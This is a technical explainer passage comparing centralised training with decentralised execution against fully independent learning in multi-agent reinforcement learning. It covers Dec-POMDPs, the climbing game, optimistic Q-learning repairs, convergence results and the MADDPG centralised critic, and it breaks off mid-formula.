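# Centralised training with decentralised execution versus fully independent learning in multi-agent reinforcement learning

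## The setting and the three ways to train several agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in one environment. The agents may be robots, video game characters or programs that route packets through a network. In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), a single training program uses what every agent observes and does to improve all of them. Once trained, each agent acts on its own observations alone. With independent learning, each agent learns from its own observations, actions and reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. CTDE is by far the more popular of the two, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026).

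### Learning from reward

Both approaches build on methods for a single agent. At each time step, the agent observes the state s of its environment, takes an action a and receives a reward r, a single number. Its policy, written π, is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

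One family of methods gets there through the action value Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Q-learning, the best-known member of the family, corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a new one that includes the reward just received. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q.

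Policy-gradient methods represent the policy directly, usually as the weights of a neural network, and adjust those weights so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. Actor-critic methods combine a policy, called the actor, with a critic that estimates values. The actor's updates use those estimates, so learning need not wait for the end of an episode. Neither the critic nor the reward is needed after training. The training algorithm uses the reward to improve the policy, but the policy does not take it as an input, so an agent can keep acting without rewards. For this reason, Amato separates the agent from the algorithm that trains it, and the separation matters a good deal when there are several agents.

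### One reward for the whole team

Two small wheeled robots make a compact example. Kraemer and Banerjee (2013), in *Rehearsal Based Multi-agent Reinforcment Learning of Decentralized Plans*, gave them the task of turning until they face each other and of recognising when they do. The standard model for a task of this kind is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has these parts:

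- a set of agents, here the two robots;
- a set of states, here every combination of the two headings, exactly one of which puts the robots face to face;
- a set of actions for each agent: turn left, emit an infrared signal, do nothing, or declare "done";
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the joint action, meaning the list of actions that all agents take at the same time step;
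- a set of observations for each agent (infrared or no infrared) and a function that gives their probabilities. A robot registers infrared only if the other robot emitted it and the two are face to face. If both emit at once, the waves interfere and neither registers anything;
- one reward function R(s, **a**), where **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ) is the joint action. The robots earn a large reward if both declare "done" while face to face and an equally large penalty if they get this wrong or only one declares it. Other actions carry a small cost;
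- a horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode, or a discount factor.

The reward function takes in every agent's actions and returns one number for the whole team, with no separate scores for individual robots. Every agent trains to maximise that number. This shared reward makes the task cooperative by definition, but not easy, partly because a single number carries little information about which agent earned it (the problem of credit assignment).

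A solution to a Dec-POMDP is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy πᵢ for each agent i. A local policy maps the agent's history hᵢ of past actions and observations to its next action. The robots need a memory because a single reading of "no infrared" could mean that the other robot was silent, that it pointed elsewhere, or that both emitted at once. They also need to divide the work before they can exchange a signal, since the robot that emits learns nothing from doing so. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, explain the general difficulty. Each agent knows only its own observations and actions, so the team has no common signal on which all its members can condition their choices. Poor sensors add to this difficulty, because even agents that pooled all their observations might not be able to work out the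 true state.

The number of possible plans grows very quickly. With two possible observations per step, an episode of five steps gives each robot 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 observation histories, and it must choose one of four actions for each. That makes 4³¹ local policies, or about 4.6 billion billion, and roughly 2 × 10³⁷ pairs of them. Cleverer search helps, but Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (a 2000 conference paper that went online in 2013) that the finite-horizon problem for two or more agents is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. This means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, although such algorithms exist for one agent that observes the full state.

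Their proof also helps show where the difficulty comes from. It uses a task in which each of two agents is shown a different square of a large grid and must name a tile for it. The environment then checks whether the two tiles could belong to one consistent pattern. Neither agent observes the other's square, so the pair can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if their policies already encode the same complete tiling. If every agent could observe the full state, most of this difficulty would disappear, because a planner could solve the problem as if for one agent and give each agent its part of the solution.

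### Changing the reward function

A mixed-motive game, also called a general-sum game, replaces the Dec-POMDP's single reward function R with a separate function Rᵢ for each agent i, so each agent receives its own reward rᵢ. States, actions and transitions are unchanged, and each reward still depends on the joint action. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) presents the version in which agents observe the state, called a stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in 1953. If agents receive only partial observations, the game is a partially observable stochastic game, and a Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all the reward functions are identical.

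Suppose the two robots belong to different people, and emitting a signal lowers the reward only for the owner of the robot that emits it. Both owners still gain when the robots line up, but each would rather the other's robot emitted the signal. This setting is called "mixed-motive" because the owners share a goal but disagree over whose robot should signal.

In a Dec-POMDP, any two joint policies can be ranked by their expected return. A mixed-motive game changes the formalism only slightly, by giving each agent its own return, but it removes this single measure, and a change that raises one agent's return may lower another's. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that somebody then has to define the goal for the whole system, because no single agent's reward supplies it.

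### Who has which information, and when

Amato sorts the field's methods into three types, which differ in what information the training algorithm receives and what information the agents have when they act.

| Regime | What the training algorithm receives | What determines an agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised training and execution | Histories, actions and observations of all agents, and the reward | A central controller's choice, based on all agents' histories |
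| CTDE | The same, and possibly the true state as well | The agent's own history |
| Decentralised training and execution | One agent's history, actions and observations, and the reward | The agent's own history |

The last row describes independent learning under a longer name. Terminology is inconsistent throughout this literature. For example, Maisonhaute and colleagues found "joint-action learner" used both for a single controller that runs all the agents and for an agent that takes the others' actions into account but decides for itself.

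*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes centralised training and execution as a single agent whose policy maps the joint history to the joint action. Any single-agent method can therefore be used, and because the controller has all the information, it can in principle outperform any scheme in which agents act on partial views. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, which is why some algorithms become impractical for large systems, as Maisonhaute and colleagues note. Ten agents with 5 actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. A standard Q-network has one output per action, so a central network would need nearly ten million outputs, while ten separate networks would need 50 in total. The number of joint observations also grows exponentially with the number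 of agents.

A central controller can avoid comparing every joint action by choosing for one agent at a time, taking its earlier choices into account. With ten agents and 5 options each, it compares 5 options ten times instead of about ten million combinations at once. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a similar method, controlling all its units with one central agent and picking the parts of each action in sequence. But the controller must still receive every agent's observations and send back every agent's orders at every step, which won't work for rescue robots, for example, that spread out under rubble where radio fails. The need for communication is therefore a stronger argument against central control than the number of joint actions.

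CTDE trains agents centrally but does not use a central controller when they act. During training, the algorithm may use any information, including the other agents' observations, actions and policies, and even the true state of a simulator, as long as the finished local policies can run without it. The two dominant families of methods are centralised critics and value factorisation. In the first, a critic with access to every agent's information trains actors that each have only their own. In the second, the algorithm builds a team value from per-agent values so that each agent can choose its best action alone. CTDE is the only one of the three regimes that requires a separate training phase, typically in a simulator, before the agents are deployed.

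Decentralised training and execution makes the fewest assumptions. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own data. It is the only choice when there is no joint training phase and the agents must learn in the environment where they work. Its main problem is non-stationarity, meaning that each agent's environment changes as the other agents learn. Amato notes that the methods he groups under this heading assume that all the agents run the same algorithm and update at the same moments, and any convergence guarantees they have depend on this. Many successful implementations also use parameter sharing, in which several agents use one neural network trained on all their data. Amato counts that as a form of CTDE. Much of what is described as independent learning in published experiments therefore involves some coordination, even if only by a researcher who starts all the runs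 together.

### Where the idea came from

The division between central planning and local action is older than reinforcement learning. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed starting the scientific study of organisations with a particularly simple kind, the team. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a number of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may base them on different information. This is close to a verbal description of a Dec-POMDP. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, describe how such a team would reach its best result. A central authority works out what information the members are likely to observe. It then tells each member what message to send and what action to take for each piece of information. The members follow these instructions,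 and nobody has to pay or watch them, because "interests are fully shared".

Planning research on Dec-POMDPs adopted the same arrangement. Bernstein and colleagues described their subject as "centralized planning for distributed agents". In Oliehoek and colleagues' description, the planner works off-line with the entire model, then distributes the plans. During execution, each agent has only the joint policy and its own history of actions and observations. These planning methods required every transition and observation probability in advance, and people rarely know these in practice.

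Reinforcement learning removes that requirement because agents learn from experience. But Kraemer and Banerjee found that the learning methods in use for Dec-POMDPs made agents learn under the same restrictions they would face in the field, and they saw no reason for this. Robots that train in a laboratory can have an overhead camera and a computer that sends each robot both headings. Kraemer and Banerjee compared this to a theatre rehearsal, where actors have prompters and take breaks that they will not get during the performance. In their algorithm, an outside observer tells each agent the hidden state and the other agents' last actions during training. The agent first learns what would be best with that information, then learns to predict the information from its own history, so that the final policy can work without being given it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Rehearsal for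 Decentralized Planning* (Kraemer and Banerjee, 2016) presents a later version and reports that the extra information sped up learning and gave near-optimal results on many of the existing benchmark problems.

CTDE is popular but has no agreed definition. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) wrote that to the best of his knowledge CTDE "has never been formally defined", and he repeated the remark in 2026. He uses the term broadly, to cover any information or coordination that is available during learning but not during execution. Some methods are still hard to classify under this usage. For example, if agents learn separately but agree beforehand on a list of random seeds, he thinks the method could be classed as either CTDE or decentralised training.

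The vagueness does little harm when one laboratory trains one team. It starts to matter when agents have different principals (the people or organisations whose interests they should serve) or different developers (the organisations that train them). A company building robots for two rival clients could train them together in one simulator and record every observation, but would have no shared reward to train them on. Two companies building robots for the same rescue service would have a shared reward, but could not train the robots jointly unless they opened their simulators and models to each other. Pratt and Zeckhauser list differing objectives among the things that make team theory inapplicable. Amato is less categorical about CTDE. He thinks it fits cooperative settings most naturally but may also apply to competitive and mixed ones, depending on what information the trainer can observe.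 Which parts of CTDE are techniques that would still work with several principals or developers, and which are assumptions about who is training whom?

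## How independent learning works and where it breaks

With independent learning, no developer has to share its simulator, observations or models with anyone else. But the guarantees of single-agent algorithms hold for an environment that stays the same, and here each agent's environment changes as the other agents learn.

### From Q-learning to IPPO

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared hunters that learned separately with hunters that shared what they saw or learned. They chased randomly moving prey on a grid, and each could locate the nearest prey only within a limited field of view. The separate learners used what researchers now call independent Q-learning. In the general form that Amato gives, agent i keeps its own action values and corrects them after every step:

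Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α [ r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ]

This is the usual Q-learning rule with the agent's own history hᵢ in place of the state. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest value and sometimes explores by picking one at random. It then receives the reward and a new observation, adds its action and the observation to its history to form hᵢ′, and applies the update. The rule doesn't include the other agents, but they still affect the update because the reward and the next observation depend on the joint action.

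In Tan's hardest task, two hunters had to corner a prey together. With two prey on the grid, each independent hunter learned to head straight for one. The pair received a reward when they happened to choose the same prey and a penalty otherwise, and their performance kept fluctuating. Hunters that could also see their partner learned slowly at first because they had many more situations to learn about, but they eventually performed clearly better.

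Independent actor-critic replaces the table of values with two networks per agent, an actor πᵢ and a critic Vᵢ. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced it as a baseline for their own centralised method, COMA. After each step the critic's error is

δᵢ = r + γ Vᵢ(hᵢ′) − Vᵢ(hᵢ)

A positive δᵢ means that things went better than the critic expected. The agent then adjusts the actor's weights ψᵢ and the critic's weights θᵢ:

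ψᵢ ← ψᵢ + α δᵢ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)
θᵢ ← θᵢ + η δᵢ ∇ Vᵢ(hᵢ)

Here α and η are step sizes. The first line makes the chosen action more probable if δᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative. The second line moves the critic's estimate towards what happened.

Independent PPO, or IPPO, limits how far each of these steps can go. It applies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, to every agent. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, first add up the critic's errors over several future steps, giving later ones less weight. The result is the advantage Aᵢ, an estimate of how much better the action was than the agent's average behaviour. With ρ as the action's new probability divided by its old one, the actor maximises the average of

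min( ρ Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits and ε is 0.2. If an action had probability 0.10 and turned out well, the agent gains nothing in this objective by raising it above 0.12 until it has collected new data. IPPO limits changes to the critic in a similar way. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed both limits, the agents did poorly on all six StarCraft maps in that test, and a lower learning rate did not make up for the loss. They suspect that clipping suppresses the updates that would most disrupt the other agents. The test supports the claim that clipping matters, but it doesn't establish why.

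### Non-stationarity

Suppose that every agent sees the state s. The probability that agent i reaches state s′ after its action aᵢ is then

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ) Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

The sum runs over **a**₋ᵢ, the possible actions of all the other agents, and the product runs over those agents' policies πⱼ. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses this formula to define "kernel drift", the change in Pᵢ as the others update. Agent i's expected reward for an action is an average of the same kind, so it drifts too. If the other agents stopped learning, both quantities would stay fixed and agent i would face an ordinary single-agent problem, as Q-learning's convergence proof assumes. According to Amato, it is an open question which assumptions would make independent Q-learning converge and what it would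 converge to.

Deep Q-learning makes this worse because each agent stores past transitions in a replay memory and trains on random samples of them. This steadies the network and gets more use out of each experience, but old transitions record what happened when the agent's partners behaved differently. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent without a replay memory can keep up with partners that change gradually, while one with a memory keeps training on their outdated behaviour. Earlier researchers had shortened or disabled the memory, but lost much of its benefit. Amato adds that when agents sample their memories separately, they no longer learn from the same events, which makes training noisy.

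In *A Case for Decentralized Model-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Niedziółka-Domański (2026) trained agents to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. Three independent deep Q-learners did not improve in 200,000 episodes, although each could see the positions of all the agents and landmarks. Agents that each learned a private model of the environment, and used it to look one step ahead, did about as well as a standard CTDE method. Niedziółka-Domański attributes the difference to non-stationarity, whose effects the private model is meant to reduce by reacting slowly to changes in the other agents' behaviour. However, the model-based agents also trained their value functions only on fresh experience, so some of the gain may come from avoiding stale data.

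### Credit assignment

A shared reward would be hard to learn from even if no agent's policy changed. If ten agents each succeed or fail independently with the same probability, and the team reward is the number of successes, nine-tenths of the variance in any one agent's reward comes from the other nine. An agent will often see a good action followed by a low reward, or a bad action followed by a high one. It can average out this noise by collecting more data, as long as the other agents' policies stay fixed. Under non-stationarity this no longer works, because some of the data is out of date by the time the agent has collected enough.

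Exploration adds to the noise. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one explores is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1, this is 19% with two agents and 65% with ten. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) tested the effect of team size in a coordination game where one payoff was random. Carefully tuned independent Q-learning found the best joint action in 98% of trials with three agents but only 6% with four. When the payoffs were not random, it succeeded every time, even with five agents. It could therefore handle partners' exploration or a random payoff, but not both in a larger team.

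One possible solution is to give each agent its own reward. However, Foerster and colleagues note in the COMA paper that such rewards are often unavailable in cooperative tasks and tend not to encourage agents to make sacrifices for the team.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier devised a very small game in which independent learners go wrong (*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, 1998). One agent picks a row of a payoff table while the other picks a column, and both receive the number in the chosen cell. The game has only one state, and the agents play it repeatedly.

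| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Middle** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is plainly top and left, for 11. But at the start of training both agents choose more or less at random. Against a random partner, the row agent's actions average

- top: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 ≈ −6.3
- middle: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 ≈ −5.7
- bottom: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 ≈ 1.7

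so it learns to prefer the bottom row. The column agent's averages are about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so it learns to prefer the right column. They settle on a payoff of 5. With its partner on the right, the row agent soon finds that the middle row pays 6. With its partner in the middle row, the column agent finds that the centre pays 7. There they stay. If the row agent alone moves away, the payoff drops to −30 or 0, and if the column agent alone does, it drops to −30 or 6. Such a point, where no agent gains by changing its own action alone, is a Nash equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier saw the agents take this path in their experiments.

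To reach 11, both agents have to switch at once, but their learned values do not favour switching. If the column agent plays only left or centre, the row agent does better with top than with middle only when the column agent plays left more than 37/78 of the time, or about 47%. A column agent that has settled on centre and explores at random in 10% of plays will choose left in about 3%, so top averages −27.6 and middle 5.7. The agents will play top and left together by chance about once in 900 plays, but top's average stays low because it earns −30 far more often than 11.

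Real learners do not follow best responses exactly, so "never" would still be too strong. Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of plain independent Q-learning with a well-tuned exploration schedule, and 16% ended at 11. Success is sensitive to that schedule, though. In a related game, changing only how fast exploration faded raised the success rate from 0% to 97%.

The agents' ignorance of each other's actions does not fully explain these failures. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observed their partner's actions and learned a value for every joint action, and these performed much like the independent learners. They knew the reward for each combination, but they still judged their own actions by what the partner was currently likely to do. It is unclear how often realistic tasks resemble this game. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found no sign of the problem in their StarCraft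 tasks, perhaps because a long battle lets agents break one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones.

### Repairs and what they assume

Several repairs make the agents optimistic. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, never lowers an estimate:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← max { Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′) }

Optimistic agents ignore bad results because these probably came from a partner's mistake, which the partner will stop making. In the climbing game, the row agent's values rise to 11, 7 and 5, so it picks top, and its partner picks left for the same reason. To handle ties between equally good joint actions, each agent also sticks with whichever action last raised its best estimate. These rules provably find the best policies if all agents see the state and neither rewards nor transitions are random, but they become unreliable when either is random.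 Matignon and colleagues tested a version of the game where middle and centre pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, for the same average of 7. Optimistic agents record the 14, which beats 11, so their success rate fell from 100% to 7%.

Hysteretic Q-learning, a less extreme method, uses the normal step size α when a result is better than expected and a smaller one, β, when it is worse. If β is a tenth of α, the row agent's estimates against a random partner settle near 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2, instead of −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. The column agent's settle near 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4. Both agents therefore start with the actions that lead to the payoff of 11. Matignon and colleagues measured 100% success in the ordinary climbing game and 82% in the version with one random payoff, but 0% when every payoff was random. The method assumes that worse-than-expected results come more often from partners than from the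 environment, and someone has to choose β to match how much the partners explore.

Lenient Q-learning reduces this optimism over time. Each history-action pair has a temperature T, which starts high and falls every time the agent updates that pair. The agent ignores a worse-than-expected result with probability 1 − exp(−KT), where K is a constant. At first it ignores nearly all such results, and later it behaves like a plain Q-learner. This suits partners whose mistakes become rarer at roughly the rate the agent's temperatures fall. A partner that starts learning late would make its mistakes after the agent had stopped ignoring bad results.

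All three repairs also take it for granted that the partner is trying to maximise the same reward. The optimism has no justification otherwise.

Foerster and colleagues propose two remedies for stale replay data. The first stores with each transition the probability that the other agents gave to their actions. When the agent replays the transition, the algorithm weights it by the current probability divided by the stored one. If a partner chose an action with probability 1/3 then and would choose it with probability 1/30 now, the transition counts a tenth as much. These weights can vary wildly, and computing them requires access to every agent's past and present policies. The second remedy adds a "fingerprint", an extra input that marks the age of the data, so the network can learn what an action was worth at each stage of training instead of blending the stages together. An agent can keep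 track of time on its own, but this helps only if the age of the data indicates how its partners behaved. The method would fail if a developer updated a partner at unannounced times.

Amato describes another fix for experience replay, in which agents sample experiences from the same time steps, each from its own replay buffer. To do this, they number episodes and steps the same way, keep buffers of equal size and use the same random seeds. They exchange no data during training, but someone has to configure them together beforehand.

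### What is proved about convergence

Claus and Boutilier proved that in games like theirs, with one state and a shared reward, the probability that independent Q-learners play some Nash equilibrium approaches 1. The proof assumes that every agent keeps trying every action, learning rates fall in the standard way and exploration gradually dies out. The equilibrium need not be the best one, so one with a reward of 7 satisfies the result. They also warn that as exploration dies out, each shift along the path to an equilibrium takes longer, so the guarantee may be of little practical use in complicated games.

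Policy gradients have a stronger result, which Amato credits to Peshkin and colleagues (2000). Because the agents choose separately, the probability of a joint action is the product of their individual probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

log π(**a** | **h**) = log π₁(a₁ | h₁) + … + log πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

The log-probability of a joint action is a sum of one term per agent, so differentiating it with respect to agent i's weights leaves only agent i's term. The simplest policy-gradient method multiplies the resulting gradient by the return, which all agents on the team share. An agent learning alone therefore computes exactly the part of the gradient that a central trainer would compute for it. If all agents update together on the same episodes, they perform gradient ascent on the team's return and converge to a local optimum under mild assumptions. According to Amato, no known multi-agent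 algorithm is guaranteed to reach the global optimum under partial observability, so this limit also applies to centralised training.

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman et al., 2021) extends the guarantee to potential games, some of which have no shared reward. In a potential game, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, its return changes by the same amount as a single function common to all agents. Any game with a shared reward is a potential game, with the team's return as the function. The paper proves that independent policy gradient converges to Nash policies in potential games, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. Most mixed-motive games are not potential games.

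IPPO has no comparable guarantee. Su and Lu (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Optimization*, show that an independent critic estimates the value of an agent's action averaged over what the others currently do. Each agent then improves against partners who are about to change. The two robots of the earlier example could run into this. If both are silent, each would do better to emit a signal, but if both start emitting, neither learns anything. Su and Lu derived a lower bound on how much the team's return J changes in one round:

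J(new) − J(old) ≥ (1/N) Σ Lᵢ − M Σ √Dᵢ − C Σ Dᵢ

N is the number of agents, Lᵢ is agent i's own estimated gain, Dᵢ measures how far its policy has moved, and M and C are constants. Each term involves only one agent, so each agent can maximise its own term without knowing the others. If all of them do, the team's return cannot fall. The practical algorithm replaces the constants with coefficients that adapt during training, and it did better than IPPO in most of the paper's tests. The guarantee holds only if every agent follows the same rule, because one agent with a different update could make the right-hand side negative.

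### What counts as independent

In the independent actor-critic baseline that Foerster and colleagues used for COMA, all the agents shared one actor and one critic. The agents still behaved differently because each had its own observations and an identifying number. Foerster and colleagues called the learning independent because the critic estimated each value from one agent's history and action alone. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues likewise shared the actor's and critic's weights across agents in IPPO. Because of this parameter sharing, the standard versions of IPPO count as CTDE in Amato's usage, though versions without parameter sharing can also perform well.

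The disagreement is about whether "independent" describes what a network takes as input or how it learns. An agent in a parameter-sharing team acts on local information, but it learns from the whole team's experience, and its partners' policies change whenever its own does. In 1993, Tan classed two hunters that updated one common policy as *cooperative* rather than independent, and they learned much faster than the independent pair.

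Later papers often don't distinguish agents that share a network from agents that each have their own. Yamaguchi describes a method as "fully independent" Q-learning although all the agents train one network from one replay memory. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) rules out any training signal from a central source or from neighbouring agents, yet lists IPPO among the fully decentralised methods without mentioning its shared weights. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* does label the parameter-sharing variants separately. Some studies keep the networks separate. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of European carbon prices, gives each simulated market participant its own critic and argues that this suits a market in which competitors share no information.

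| Learners | Networks or value tables | Training data | Algorithm and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan's independent hunters | Separate | Separate | Common |
| COMA's baseline, by Foerster and colleagues | Shared | Pooled | Common |
| IPPO, by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Shared | Pooled | Common |
| Yamaguchi's Q-learners | Shared | Pooled | Common |
| IPPO in *EU-ETS under attack?* | Separate | Separate | Common |

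The last column is the same throughout, because in each case one research team wrote the code and started all the agents together. Separate developers would not do this. A strict definition of independence that fits their situation has four conditions:

- **No shared parameters.** Each agent has its own networks, and nobody copies or averages weights between them.
- **No shared data.** Each agent learns only from its own observations, actions and reward. There is no common replay memory, exchange of gradients or agreed list of random seeds.
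- **No shared algorithm.** Each developer chooses its own learning method, network design and settings, and cannot count on the others to choose the same.
- **No shared schedule.** Agents may start, update and stop learning at different times, without telling each other.

The definition leaves the reward open. Strictly independent agents may share one or have conflicting ones.

Few of the results above hold under all four conditions. The convergence guarantees no longer apply, although Amato notes that the methods may still work well in some domains. Learning at different times can help, because if only one agent learns while the rest stay fixed, it faces a stationary problem and single-agent methods apply again. Agents that take turns learning reach a local optimum for the team, provided that someone assigns the turns. Without such an arrangement, a new agent may still happen to join partners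 that have stopped learning. It can then learn a good response to those particular partners, but only until a developer updates one of them.

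## Centralised critics: MADDPG, COMA and MAPPO

Centralised critics are one of the two main forms of CTDE. Agents need their critics only during training, so the critics can use information that the actors lack.

### The common pattern

In the basic version that Amato describes, each agent i has an actor πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), whose only input is the agent's own history. A single critic Q(**h**, **a**) takes the histories **h** and actions **a** of all the agents. Each training step then goes as follows:

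1. Every agent picks an action from its own policy, and the environment returns the shared reward r and a new observation for each agent.
2. Each agent adds its action and observation to its history and picks its next action.
3. The training program computes the critic's error, δ = r + γ Q(**h**′, **a**′) − Q(**h**, **a**), and adjusts the critic to reduce it.
4. The program moves each actor's weights in the direction Q(**h**, **a**) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ).

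The critic affects the actors only in step 4, where it supplies a single number. The rest of that expression depends on agent i's own history and action. When training ends, the developer can delete the critic and install one actor on each robot.

Although the critic has central information, it estimates the return of the agents' current local policies, not the return a central controller could achieve. That second estimate would be misleading because the agents could never act on the controller's information. Most versions subtract a baseline, usually the average value V(**h**), so that an action becomes more probable only if it did better than expected. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that fully trained central and local critics give the actors the same gradient on average, so any benefit of a central critic has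 to come from how well the critics learn in practice.

### MADDPG

Multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, or MADDPG, comes from Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. Their starting point is that non-stationarity disappears from the transition probabilities if the learner knows everyone's actions:

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π₁, …, πₙ) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π₁′, …, πₙ′)

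The next state depends on the agents' actions, regardless of which policies chose them. If one of the two robots emits an infrared signal while they face each other, the other detects it whatever policy produced the signal. This also makes replay memories safer to use, because a stored transition that includes every agent's action is still a correct example of how the environment works after the partners have changed their behaviour.

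However, this argument covers only a single step. The long-run value of a joint action also depends on what the other agents do afterwards, which changes as they learn. Lyu and colleagues note that every type of critic has this problem, though they expect centralised critics to cope with it better.

MADDPG extends DDPG, a single-agent method for continuous actions such as the force of a motor. The policy μᵢ maps the agent's observation oᵢ directly to one action instead of to a set of probabilities. The gradient for agent i's actor is

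∇J(μᵢ) = E[ ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) ], with aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

Here x contains the observations of all the agents and possibly other state information. The gradient of μᵢ is with respect to the actor's weights, and the gradient of Qᵢ is with respect to agent i's action, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Suppose the critic's estimate rises by 3 for each extra newton of force, and increasing one of the actor's weights by 0.01 adds 0.02 newtons. The estimate then rises by 0.06, so the gradient for that weight is 0.06 / 0.01 = 6.

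The critic minimises the squared difference between its estimate and a target y:

L = E[ (Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) − y)² ], with y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ⁻(x′, μ₁⁻(o₁′), …, μₙ⁻(oₙ′))

The minus signs mark copies of the networks that change more slowly, which keeps the target from jumping after every update. Both expectations use samples from the replay memory. The target uses recent policies to choose the next actions, but the actor's gradient takes the other agents' actions straight from the memory, so each actor learns to respond partly to how its partners used to act. Amato notes that a later method, FACMAC, draws the other agents' actions from their current policies instead. He also criticises MADDPG's policies for using only the latest observation, though he considers this easy to fix by giving them histories.

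Lowe and colleagues compared MADDPG mainly with independently trained DDPG agents, in a simple two-dimensional world where agents move around landmarks and sometimes send signals. In one task, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target but cannot move, while a listener can move but does not know the target. After 25,000 episodes, the MADDPG listener reached the target in 84.0% of episodes and the DDPG listener in 32.0%, about the rate expected from guessing. The DDPG listener tended to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suggest that a speaker that sends the right signal early in training is still penalised, because the listener has not yet learned to follow it.

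The gain was much smaller when three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. MADDPG agents collided 0.209 times per episode, against 0.375 for DDPG, and ended up only slightly closer to the landmarks. With six agents, they collided 1.366 and 1.585 times respectively, and the distances were almost the same. In this task an agent can do fairly well by heading for a free landmark, whereas a speaker's signal is useless until the listener responds to it.

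Other tasks were competitive. In a predator-prey task, MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. In a covert communication task, Alice sends Bob an encrypted message and Eve tries to read it. Against an Eve trained with DDPG, Bob's success rate exceeded Eve's by 52.4 percentage points when Alice and Bob used MADDPG, and by 25.1 points when they used DDPG. Competing agents can also overfit to the opponents they train with. Lowe and colleagues made the agents more robust by training several policies for each one and picking one at random for each episode.

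### Separate rewards, but joint data

Each MADDPG agent i has its own critic Qᵢ, which learns to predict that agent's reward rᵢ, so the agents' rewards can be identical, partly opposed or completely opposed. This is easy to miss in descriptions that cover only cooperative tasks. Amato, for example, presents a version with one shared critic because all agents in a Dec-POMDP have the same reward.

MADDPG does assume that training has access to every agent's observations and actions. The target y also requires the other agents' policies, but Lowe and colleagues offer a way round this. Agent i can fit its own model μ̂ⱼ of agent j's policy by minimising

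−E[ log μ̂ⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ) + λ H(μ̂ⱼ) ]

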